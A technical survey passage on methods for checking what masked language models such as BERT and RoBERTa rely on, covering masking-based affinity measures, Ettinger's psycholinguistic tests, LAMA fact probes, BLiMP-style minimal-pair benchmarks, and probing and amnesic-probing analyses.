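$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

With natural logarithms, local affinity runs from 0, for identical lists, to 0.69, for lists with no word in common. If "ball", "target" and "bus" were the only candidates, and masking "goalkeeper" changed their probabilities from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the local affinity would be 0.28. Because it covers the whole list, it can detect a change even when the true word was never a likely answer. It isn't symmetrical, since "goalkeeper" can affect "ball" more than the reverse.

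Local affinity also depends on the particular word at *j*, whereas the mutual information between two positions is an average over all the words that could appear there. *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (2026) gives an example from a masked diffusion model that fills in Sudoku grids. When the digit 1 has to go into one of two cells, each cell's list of predictions shows only that the model is uncertain. The mutual information of 0.44 nats between the cells shows that filling one removes much of the uncertainty about the other.

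### Testing RoBERTa on "so" and "that"

"It was so big that it fell over", "I was so happy that I was freed" and "I was so certain that I saw you" look alike but differ in what causes what. In the first, the size caused the fall. In the second, being freed caused the happiness, and in the third, the certainty caused nothing. The grammar also differs, because "very" can replace "so" in the second and third sentences, but "It was very big that it fell over" is wrong. If RoBERTa has learned the difference, it should give "so" a high probability only in sentences like the first, where "so" is required.

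Rozner and colleagues masked "so" in 277 sentences of these types, which Zhou and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. A probability cut-off of 0.78 sorted 272 of them (98%) correctly. Always choosing the "so big that it fell" type would have scored about 66%. The researchers picked the cut-off after seeing the results, but almost any value between 0.6 and 0.9 would have worked nearly as well. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers, trained on vectors from larger models, had scored between 68% and 87%.

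The score of 272 includes corrections to the data. At first, 11 sentences seemed to be on the wrong side. The researchers found that three of these had the wrong label and three were invalid or too unclear to classify. For example, "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy" had the same label as the sentence about being freed, although the humour clearly caused the purchase. Finding such mistakes is useful, but the researchers rechecked only the sentences where the model disagreed with the label, so the corrections could only raise its score. Without the corrections, the score would be 266 out of 277, still 96%. The real failures included "a friend was so adamant that I tried it", where RoBERTa gave "so" too low a probability.

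Global affinity can't show which words made "so" likely, so the researchers measured local affinity in sentences with more than one "that". In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", "so" belongs with the second "that", because the telling is the result of the excitement. In all 31 test sentences, masking the right "that" changed the prediction for "so" more than masking any other "that" did. One sentence had five instances of "that", and the right one was the fourth. A model that simply linked "so" to the nearest "that" would have failed many of these sentences. This is much better evidence that the model uses grammar than a correct prediction of "so" would be, although the researchers wrote many of the extra clauses themselves.

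### From "day after day" to new phrases

In phrases like "day after day", the same noun appears on both sides of a preposition. A model could memorise the common ones, so Rozner and colleagues picked 100 nouns at random and had GPT-4 write sentences using them in this pattern. One of the researchers, who didn't know RoBERTa's scores, rated how natural the sentences sounded, and 162 passed. With "upon" and "after", RoBERTa usually gave the repeated noun a high probability, although most of these phrases probably weren't in its training data.

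When one noun in a phrase like "automation after automation" is masked, the other stays visible, so the model can copy it. The model has to learn that this pattern calls for a copy, and it didn't always make one. In a sentence with that phrase, RoBERTa gave the first noun a probability of 0.98 but the second only 0.017, because it gave higher probabilities to dates such as "1950" after "after", which are reasonable given the words before the gap.

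The researchers hadn't checked whether the phrases were in RoBERTa's training text of about 30 billion words. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) made this check in *BabyLM's First Constructions* for a model from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. They tested eight models trained on 10 or 100 million words. The best was a GPT-BERT, which learns from both masked and next-word prediction. The table gives the average probability of the nouns in natural-sounding phrases that never occurred in the training text of the 100-million-word GPT-BERT.

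| Model | "upon" (%) | "after" (%) | "by" (%) | "to" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 81.3 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 17.7 | 13.8 | 29.7 | 11.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, about 30 billion words | 94.4 | 80.7 | 68.3 | 94.1 |

The 81% average is strong evidence that a model can extend the pattern to new phrases after training on only 100 million words. However, that was the best small model's score with its best preposition. Another model trained on 100 million words scored 0.2% with "upon", so that amount of text isn't enough by itself.

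Patterns with fixed words were sometimes harder to predict. In phrases like "not on trial, let alone guilty", the GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words gave "let" and "alone" each a probability of about 94%. When "much less" was used the same way, the model gave "much" 62% and "less" 52%. "Much less" was almost twice as common as "let alone" in the training text, but only about 13% of its uses had this meaning. The rest were ordinary comparisons like "worked much less than Mary".

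### When two clues do the same job

Rozner and colleagues found the main weakness of their method in two sentences about the band Green Day. In "My favorite band is Green Day", masking "band" clearly changed the predictions for the name. In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", masking either "band" or "concert" alone changed them very little, because the other word was enough to suggest the name. Invented figures for "Day" illustrate the problem.

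| Visible clues | Probability of "Day" |
|---|---|
| "band" and "concert" | 0.96 |
| "concert" only | 0.94 |
| "band" only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.08 |

Someone who masked one word at a time would find effects of 0.02 and 0.01 and conclude that neither word mattered, but together the two words account for 0.88. The absence of an effect from masking one word therefore doesn't show that the prediction is independent of that word.

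Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem in experiments on the internal parts of networks. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we removed one rock at a time, the bottle would still break, and we would wrongly conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller thinks that causes inside a network more often add up than completely replace each other, in which case removing one would still have some effect.

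Partial overlap is easy to find in ordinary text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From BERT to LLMs*, tested BERT on Chinese classifiers, words that come between a number and a noun, rather like "sheets" in "three sheets of paper". BERT had to choose the right one from 172. To hide parts of the sentence, the researchers blocked BERT's attention to them instead of using mask tokens.

| Text hidden from BERT | Accuracy (%) |
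|---|---|
| None | 62.3 |
| Everything after the noun | 60.9 |
| Everything before the classifier | 58.4 |
| The noun | 33.2 |
| Everything after the classifier, including the noun | 25.6 |

The noun is by far the most important clue. Hiding the text after it lowers the score by only 1.4 points. But if the noun is already hidden, hiding the rest of the text after the classifier lowers the score by another 7.6 points. Some of that drop may come from adjectives between the classifier and the noun, but the later words probably also carry information that helps BERT only when the noun is missing.

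### When a strong link is only an association

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a large effect. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", RoBERTa gave "hardware" a probability of 0.92, mostly because of "hammer". Local affinity showed a strong link between the two words. No rule of grammar connects them, and the model doesn't need to track what Alice did to make the connection, because hardware stores sell hammers and the words often occur together.

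Rozner and colleagues conclude that a strong affinity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a grammatical pattern. The "Green Day" sentence contains a fixed name but lacks the expected link to "band", while the hardware store sentence has a strong link with no grammatical pattern behind it. Some links in the same grid do reflect grammar, such as the one between "went" and "bought", which share a tense, but the numbers alone don't distinguish the two kinds of link.

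A checker can often tell whether a prediction depends on an associated word or on the events described by keeping the word and changing the events, as with "beekeeper" and "hive". For example, the checker could use "Alice dropped a hammer outside the [hardware] store". The "so" and "that" sentences were more informative because they contained several copies of the same word, and only the grammar determined which copy mattered. Altering the model's internal parts can give more evidence about how a link works.

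### Masking sets of words

Masking several words together can reveal redundant clues, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 20-word sentence with one word hidden has 19 possible clues. Testing them one at a time takes 19 runs, and testing every pair takes 171 more. Testing every possible set takes more than 524,000, and each extra word doubles that number. Mueller makes the same point about the parts of a network, where there are far more combinations, and suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The search removes the part with the largest effect, remeasures the effects of the rest, and repeats.

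Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also recalculate the importance of every word after each round of masking, because a word may become important only after another is masked. In the "Green Day" example, masking "concert" first would raise the effect of "band" from 0.02 to 0.87. But both effects start out tiny, so a greedy search could spend several rounds on other words before reaching either. A beam search, which Madsen and colleagues also use, follows several promising orders of masking at once, so it is less likely to miss such a pair.

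Mueller recommends both removing causes that are present and adding them where they are absent. To add clues to a sentence, the checker would mask all the suspected clues and restore one at a time. Restoring "band" alone would raise the probability of "Day" from 0.08 to 0.95, which would show the dependence that masking "band" alone had hidden. Restoring single words fails where the model needs two clues together, as with "not" and "bad" in "The film was not bad, and we [liked] it", so removing either one is the better test there. Using both methods takes only about twice as many runs as using one.

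### The trouble with heavy masking

Masking half the words in a sentence also gives BERT an input unlike almost anything in its training, which replaced only about 12% of tokens with masks. A prediction may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the hidden words mattered. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that the vectors BERT and RoBERTa compute for a text move further from those of ordinary text as more of its tokens are hidden, although hiding a couple of tokens in a long text made little difference.

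Local affinity is fairly safe in this respect, since it masks only two words, or 13% of a 15-word sentence. Other methods mask much more of the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* masks every word from a certain point to the end, then compares BERT's predictions with and without one earlier word. When that point is near the start of the sentence, BERT receives little besides masks.

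Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on heavily masked text while fine-tuning it as a classifier. They left half of the examples intact and masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in the rest. Methods that measure a word's importance by masking it became consistently more accurate. This approach suits a classifier, which needs fine-tuning anyway, but anyone studying how the original RoBERTa fills in a blank would be testing a different model.

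Extra masks may hurt a model's predictions even if it was trained on heavily masked text. Masked diffusion language models train on every degree of masking, but Piskorz and colleagues found that some still did worse when extra masks followed the one to be filled. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch on masked text, became steadily less accurate as the number of masks grew. Dream, which began as a next-word model, lost 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 extra masks. The extra masks hid no clues, so their presence must have caused the decline.

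A checker can allow for the effect of the number of masks by masking equally many unrelated words in a separate test. Madsen and colleagues apply a similar standard: masking the supposedly important words has to do more harm than masking random ones. If masking "band" and "concert" reduces the probability of "Day" to 0.08, while masking "saw" and "favorite" leaves it at 0.93, the number of masks can't explain the difference.

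## What systematic benchmarks add, and where they fail too

Editing a sentence can show which words a prediction depends on in that sentence. A benchmark makes the same kind of comparison over hundreds or thousands of sentences. Its builders choose the sentences before they see any predictions and score every answer by the same rule, which gives a success rate that people can compare between models or with the score of a simpler method. But like a hand checker, the builders have to choose which words to hide and which answers to accept, and one bad template can spoil a thousand items.

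### Ettinger's three tests

Ettinger's tests of BERT fall between a hand check and a large benchmark. They have fixed items, fixed scoring and controls, but are small enough for one person to read the wrong guesses. The sentences came from experiments in which the N400 brain response did not reflect information that people use when they have time to fill in the blank. Ettinger expected a model that ignored part of the text to do badly on such sentences.

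The first test has 34 two-sentence passages. In one, a man can't get a red colour off his face after a kiss, and he asks the woman to "stop wearing that [lipstick]". Almost anything a person can wear would fit the second sentence, so the model has to infer the answer from the first. The answers never appear in the passages, but people mostly agree on them. To find out what BERT was using, Ettinger shuffled the first sentence, cut the second down to the two words before the blank, or did both.

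| Text given to the model | BERT-base, top guess right (%) | BERT-large, top guess right (%) | BERT-large, right word in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences intact | 23.5 | 35.3 | 52.9 |
| First sentence shuffled | 14.1 | 17.4 | 39.2 |
| Second sentence cut short | 14.7 | 17.6 | 32.4 |
| Both changes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 21.3 |

With the text intact, BERT-large's top guess was right for 12 of the 34 passages. Shuffling the words in the first sentence halved that number, so BERT was using their order, although part of the drop may only reflect how strange shuffled text is. Many of the passages BERT still got right after a change contained a giveaway, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess.

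BERT's wrong guesses show more about why it failed than the percentages do. In one passage, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from a neighbour. BERT-large's top five guesses were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". In another, snow has blocked the drive and Albert's father hands him a [blank]. BERT-large guessed "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper". All of these words fit the second sentence of the passage but don't reflect the first. BERT could have had the same score of 35.3% if it had followed every story and picked slightly wrong words.

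The second test reverses who does what. "Served" is a good ending for "which customer the waitress had [blank]" but a poor one for "which waitress the customer had [blank]". BERT-large gave the ending a higher probability in the right version in 86.4% of cases, but by more than 0.01 in only 43.2%. Its top five predictions included people's most common answer 37.5% of the time. When Ettinger replaced both nouns with "one" and "other", that fell to 14.8%, so the model was using the nouns. In the restaurant example, the reversal lowered the probability of "served" by about 0.6, but BERT still ranked it above any verb that better describes what a customer might do to a waitress.

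### A robin is not a bird

Ettinger's third test uses 18 nouns, each with a true and a false category, such as "bird" and "tree" for "robin". In sentences like "A robin is a", BERT-large gave the true category a higher probability than the false one for all 18 nouns. In sentences like "A robin is not a", the false category makes the sentence true, but BERT-large never gave it the higher probability. Its top five predictions after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

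The 0% is a slightly unfair measure of a model that learns to predict what people write. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, and so many words could fill the blank in the negative sentences that Ettinger didn't score the top guesses on them. The more serious problem is that the model ranked "robin" and "bird" first, even though they are among the few nouns that make the sentence false.

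On the affirmative sentences, BERT-large's top guess matched the expected category only 44.4% of the time, a low score for such easy questions. Every error repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", and the category was always in the top five, so the model looks better from its individual guesses than from its score.

Ettinger also tried 16 contexts from a study of how natural negative sentences sound. Eight were things that people might well say, such as that quitting smoking "isn't very [easy]", and eight were less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very [bad]". BERT-large preferred the true ending in all of the natural sentences and none of the less natural ones. Someone trying a single sentence by hand would conclude that BERT did or didn't understand "not" depending on whether they chose the one about smoking or the one about the robin.

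Ettinger suspects that BERT had simply seen more statements like the natural ones in training, and the lists of predictions fit that explanation. After "Most smokers find that quitting is very", the top two guesses were the opposites "difficult" and "easy". For a fast food dinner on a first date, the top five guesses included "good", "nice" and "romantic" after both "is very" and "isn't very".

### Asking a masked model for facts

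*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a large fill-in-the-blank test of knowledge. It puts facts from databases into templates, such as "Dante was born in [Florence]". One part covers 41 kinds of fact from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 facts of each kind. Another has 305 rewritten quiz questions. Every model chooses from the same list of about 21,000 single tokens. On the quiz questions, BERT-large had the right answer among its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system trained to extract facts from text.

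Petroni and colleagues argue that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better template might draw out a correct answer that theirs missed. That is a good argument about wrong answers, but it doesn't account for correct answers that were only good guesses.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) read through BERT's answers for *E-BERT* and noticed that many looked like guesses based on names. For the native language of French-speaking actors, BERT-base predicted French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. Checking only Marais would have made the model look more knowledgeable than it was.

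To measure the effect, they first deleted questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each person's first name and surname suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses.

| Questions | BERT-base (%) | BERT-large (%) | BERT-base with names replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
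| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers inside the name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The last column is a control, a version of the model in which the researchers replaced each name with a vector for the person or thing itself, learned by another program from Wikipedia. Its score barely changed when the questions with helpful names were deleted, so the remaining questions weren't simply harder. BERT-base lost almost a third of its score. It may not have been guessing from the name on every deleted question, though, since it could have learned that Marais spoke French and also associated the name with French.

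The template can also supply much of the answer. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tested this by hiding the subject too, so the model saw only "[blank] was born in [blank]". For most kinds of fact, the predictions for the second blank correlated strongly with those made when the subject was visible. The paper calls this "guided guessing", in which the template sets the likely answers and the subject shifts them moderately. Someone checking predictions by hand can run the same control in a few seconds.

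### Putting "not" into the question

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to LAMA's questions to make 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". It also gave "Plato" a higher probability after "Platonism is not named after" than after "Platonism is named after".

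They conclude that the models poorly distinguish positive and negative sentences. Their figures for BERT-large are more mixed. Adding "not" left the top answer unchanged 45% of the time in the largest group of Wikidata facts, 54% in another group, 42% for the quiz questions and 20% for birthplaces. So the top answer usually changed, sometimes sensibly. After "Lexus is not owned by", the top guesses were "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW".

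The complete lists changed much less than the top answers. In most groups, the rankings before and after negation had a correlation of at least 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. As a check, the researchers compared questions about different subjects, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. With two exceptions, changing the subject altered BERT's ranking more than adding "not" did.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on artificial sentences such as "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad". Groups of subjects shared the same properties, so the model could have inferred the sentences held out of training. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had trained on but only about 20% of the held-out ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. Kassner and Schütze take these results as evidence that negation is hard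 to learn by filling blanks. However, the model was just as bad at completing new affirmative sentences, so it may have struggled to generalise from this small artificial language rather than to learn "not".

Their other test, which they call mispriming, puts a distracting word in front of the question, as in "Talk? Birds can [fly]". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, and the table shows the percentage it got wrong once the distracting word was added.

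| Distracting word before "Munich is located in [Germany]" | Largest group of Wikidata facts (%) | Birthplaces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Right answer to a similar question ("Somalia?") | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| One of BERT's other likely answers ("Prussia?") | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, with 20 neutral sentences in between | 41.2 | 98.4 |

The test starts with only correct answers, so a disturbance can only lower the score. The row for random words shows how large a drop to expect from that alone, and the tempting words lowered the score far more. Kassner and Schütze think a person would ignore the extra word, but a person knows that this is a quiz, while BERT is predicting how a text continues, and a writer who has just asked "Talk?" may well go on to mention talking. One of their examples is harder to explain this way. In a sentence about Tancred, "regent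 of Antioch", who helped to conquer [Jerusalem], BERT predicted "Antioch".

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists further problems with tests of this kind, including answers that change when someone rewords the question. LAMA scores still show that BERT stores a good deal of information about the world, but they are a poor measure of how many facts it stores.

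### Minimal pairs

Many blanks have no single right answer, which makes them hard to score. A minimal pair avoids this by asking only which of two sentences the model prefers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example from BLiMP, "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". Both sentences have the same topic and nearly the same words, so an association between "explored" and "grocery" can't decide between them. With a masked model, the score for each sentence is its pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), and accuracy over *N* pairs is

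$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\text{pairs with } \text{PLL}(S_{\text{good}}) > \text{PLL}(S_{\text{bad}})\}\big|$$

When a benchmark pairs a better sentence with a worse one, guessing gives 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 90% doesn't mean the model would fill 90% of blanks correctly, because the better sentence only has to score higher than one bad alternative.

Alex Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP from templates that linguists wrote. According to *BLiMP* (2019), it has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. They also asked people to judge a sample of the pairs. *BLiMP-RO* reports that a majority of raters agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the sampled pairs, and that individual raters agreed with it in 88.6% of their judgements. A model that scored 100% would therefore agree with the answer key more often than a typical person does.

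With so many pairs, researchers can measure fairly small differences between training methods. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained otherwise similar models on 100 million words for the BabyLM challenge. Training to predict masked words gave 84.3% accuracy on BLiMP, while training to predict the next word gave 76.6%. The best mixture, with one part next-word prediction to seven parts masked-word prediction, reached 84.8%. But the same network scored 78.1% when it could read only from left to right during the test. Much of the masked models' advantage therefore comes from reading both sides of each word during the test.

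Larger models don't always score higher on grammar benchmarks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that RoBERTa beat Llama 2 on BLiMP, although Llama 2 is far larger and was trained on much more text. The best small entries also beat Llama 2 by a wide margin on rules about where question words can come from, but they did worse on words like "all" and "some".

### Newer models and other languages

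The figures from Ettinger and from Kassner and Schütze describe models that Google released in 2018, and they may not hold for newer encoders. Masked models do very well on recent tests of grammar. *SindBERT, the Sailor* (2025) reports that two versions of BERTurk, a Turkish BERT, averaged 93.8% and 95.1% on minimal pairs in 16 areas of Turkish grammar. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, a masked model won the main language track for the smallest training sets, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

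Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) automatically built more than 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. They took real sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changed a verb so that it no longer matched its subject. This method fails where the changed verb is also correct. In Turkish, "the boys walk" can take a singular verb, and in the Turkish sentences they counted, plural subjects placed before the verb went with a singular verb 84% of the time. A model that preferred the singular would be marked wrong for a grammatical choice. The researchers therefore measured how consistently verbs agree with their subjects in each language before creating its pairs.

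The agreement pairs are now so easy that they don't separate good models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes that small next-word models average 95.8% on the European languages in MultiBLiMP. RoBERT, a Romanian BERT from 2020, scores 98.3% on the Romanian part. It scores 92% on the harder pairs that linguists wrote for BLiMP-RO, while people score 96%.

RoBERT gets 90.4% of the negation pairs in the complete BLiMP-RO set right, but these pairs test a different ability from the robin sentences. Romanian requires a second negative word, so "nobody came" is literally "nobody not has come", and the pairs check whether the model prefers the grammatical version. A model could learn that rule perfectly and still complete "A robin is not a" with "bird".

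The same applies to words like "anymore", which can follow "She does not drink milk" but not "She drinks milk". *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested such words in 33 languages and found that next-word models averaged 98.5% in English. These high scores show that a model has learned where negation belongs in a sentence. It takes a test with true and false endings to show whether a newer masked model also changes its answer when "not" makes the old one false.

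### What a high score can hide

Güven and colleagues also ran a model that uses only sequences of up to five words, which shows how well a simple method can do on the same pairs.

| Language | Five-word model (%) | Average of 12 large multilingual models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 52.8 | 90.3 |
| English | 62.3 | 98.5 |
| Finnish | 89.5 | 90.9 |

The large models do about equally well in Czech and Finnish, and only the first column of figures shows that the two results support different conclusions. In Czech, the five-word model is hardly better than guessing, so the larger models must be using something more. In Finnish, the five-word model does almost as well as the larger ones, so their 90.9% is weak evidence that they connect words over longer distances.

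Some items are wrong. When people checked samples from 17 of the languages, 9.6% of their judgements flagged a pair for lacking the intended contrast. In English the figure was 30%, often because the altered sentence could still be read as correct. These rates don't estimate the share of bad items in the whole benchmark, because two thirds of each full sample were pairs on which the models most strongly preferred either the right or the wrong sentence. The researchers then corrected or discarded the flagged pairs.

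*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its template-generated sentences vary little in structure and often make no sense. A model may do badly on them because they are strange, or do well because it only has to handle a few patterns. *TatBLiMP* (2026) notes that templates produce many pairs but risk unnatural sentences, while pairs written by hand or taken from real text are better but fewer.

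Benchmarks built from real text risk contamination, meaning the model may have trained on the test material. A model that has seen the original sentence but not the altered one can prefer the original from memory. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, tries to remove sentences that models have seen in training. Tests of factual knowledge have the same weakness. *CoLAKE* (2020) points out that a rival model, K-Adapter, had trained on part of the database that LAMA takes its Wikidata questions from, which may explain why it scored slightly higher on them.

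Extending a benchmark, even carefully, can change what it measures. BLiMP-RO began with 493 pairs written by linguists, who then added 5,942 produced with help from Claude Opus 5.5. They kept a new pair only if everyone who judged it agreed. RoBERT's score rose from 92% on the first set to 95% on the second, but two large multilingual models rose from 82% to about 90%, so RoBERT's lead shrank by about half. The new pairs may be easier because people agreed on them, or because a language model tends to write typical sentences. The choice of scoring rule can also change BLiMP results by about a point.

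An average can hide where a model fails. RoBERT's accuracy ranges from 86.2% on reflexive words such as "themselves" to 100% on leaving out pronouns. *Copy First, Translate Later* mentions a Japanese benchmark on which models scored as low as 17% in some areas. That is well below chance, so the models must have consistently given the higher score to the sentence marked as wrong. Those pairs are worth reading to find out why.

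Averages over different tests can also mislead. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports that one of its masked models did poorly on most tasks but got a high overall score because of one unusual test about turning adjectives into nouns. Another model, whose training had gone wrong, scored higher overall than any of the models the paper introduced.

A single overall score would also mislead on the test sentences that Kalouli and colleagues built with forbidden answers, such as "woman" in "A mother is not a [blank]". Of the 2,780 sentences, 2,470 are about "and" and "or" and only 187 contain "not", so the score would show almost nothing about how a model handles negation.

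A model that scores well on grammar may also score poorly on tests of world knowledge. Charpentier and Samuel's best model scored 86.1% on BLiMP but only 58.4% on EWoK, which tests concepts such as where things are and how objects move. Guessing would score 50% on EWoK.

### When each method corrects the other

Reading individual predictions can correct a benchmark when it is unclear what its items measure. Poerner and colleagues found the problem with names this way. Adding questions would not have revealed it, because a larger LAMA would have contained more names like Jean. Other examples are the repeated daisies in Ettinger's test and the mislabelled "so" and "that" sentences that researchers found when they reread the items RoBERTa had got wrong.

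Güven and colleagues used a practical sampling method for this. They picked ten pairs where the models most strongly preferred the right answer, ten where the models most strongly preferred the wrong one, and ten at random. The confident errors are a good place to look for bad labels. The confident successes may contain clues that give away the answer, but only the random ten can show how common either problem is.

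A benchmark can correct a hand check when the claim is about how often a model succeeds or which of two models is better. It is also more likely to include a control that a hand check misses. Few people who see BERT complete "A robin is a" with "bird" think to add "not", but anyone can now do so for all 18 nouns in Ettinger's test.

The two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. If a model scores 98% on minimal pairs and then fails on a sentence typed in by hand, the sentence may be one of the rare failures, or it may need an ability that the pairs don't test. To find out, the checker can write 20 more sentences of the same kind, with a matched control for each. If the model fails on most of them, the benchmark has a gap, which the new sentences begin to fill.

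## What looking inside the model adds

Benchmarks and hand checks both rely on a model's predictions, and two models can make the same predictions by different means. Suppose two masked models both predict "were" in "The dogs that chased the cat [were] tired". One matches the verb to its subject, while the other matches it to the first noun in the sentence, which here is the subject. They will agree on most English sentences, because the subject usually comes first. They disagree on "Behind the dogs, the cat [was] asleep", but a checker has to suspect the first-noun rule before thinking of such a sentence.

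Mechanistic methods, which examine or alter a model's internal parts, can raise that suspicion and test it. A researcher would look for the part of the network that carries "plural" from "dogs" to the blank, change it, and see whether "were" becomes "was". If the same part also carried the number of "dogs" to the blank in the sentence about the sleeping cat, the model would be using the first noun. (If two models gave identical probabilities for every possible text, the difference inside them wouldn't matter to anyone who only reads predictions. Nobody can test every text, though.)

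### Attention heads, probes and interventions

An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The smaller BERT has 12 in each layer. At every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

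This leaves out a fixed scaling of the products. The head then adds up the values from all positions, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum to position *i*. Printing the weights as a grid shows which words a head connects.

Some of these grids appear to follow grammatical relations. Kevin Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that certain BERT heads connect verbs with their direct objects, while others connect nouns with their determiners or prepositions with their objects. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that these heads make these links with over 75% accuracy.

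A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's vectors. The classifier that recovered word order from the shuffled RoBERTa was a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019 and advise care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in the vectors.

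In a causal intervention, the researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on its output. The researcher can switch off a head, as in the experiment on the head that joins the pieces of "comptuer", or delete some information from a vector. Another option is to copy a vector from one run of the model into another (patching). Masking a context word is also an intervention, but it changes the input.

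### Information that is present in the vectors

A successful probe shows that information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it to predict words. The later layers may ignore the pattern the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) mentions an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which probes did better than chance at recovering labels that had no linguistic meaning.

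A recent study of BERT is a good example of evidence about presence alone. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four patterns:

- "She painted the wall red", where an action changes the state of something
- "He pushed the cart into the garage", where an action moves something
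- "She gave him a book", where something changes hands
- "He fought his way to the top", where someone makes progress by an action

Probes trained to identify the pattern from a single word's vector did no better than chance (25%) at layer 1. From layer 2 onwards they were right more than 90% of the time, whether they used the subject, the verb or the object. The four groups of sentences were furthest apart at layer 4. The attention that words received also differed between the patterns, most for the object and then for the verb.

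Information about the pattern therefore spreads through the sentence early on. But every sentence of the last type contains the word "way" after a word like "his", and the search for the "gave him a book" type looked for pronouns after the verb. A probe could do well by detecting these words, even if BERT had no representation of the pattern as a whole. Liu and Wu also masked no words and made no interventions, so their results can't show whether BERT uses the pattern when it fills a blank.

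Work in biology also shows that finding information in a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, studied next-word models of antibodies with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a short list of active features chosen from a very long one. A classifier could use these features to identify which gene an antibody came from with high accuracy. But when the researchers boosted a feature linked to one gene, the antibody model didn't reliably produce more antibodies of that type. Some of the features only marked positions that vary little between antibodies. With a different kind of autoencoder, the researchers did find a feature that influenced the output, and the share of antibodies from the target gene rose almost in step with the boost. The first failure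 therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the gene, because the first autoencoder may have split the relevant information across several features.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues turned probing into an intervention. They trained a classifier to predict a property from BERT's vectors, then removed the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the vector *h* becomes

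$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

which leaves nothing for that classifier to read. A new classifier may still find traces elsewhere in the vector, so they repeated the procedure until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how many words it still predicted correctly.

Deleting anything from a vector may do harm, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much damage as removing the property, there is no evidence that BERT was using the property. These are the results for masked words, which are the ones that matter for a hand check.

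| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Words predicted before (%) | Words predicted after (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3 | 13.2 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
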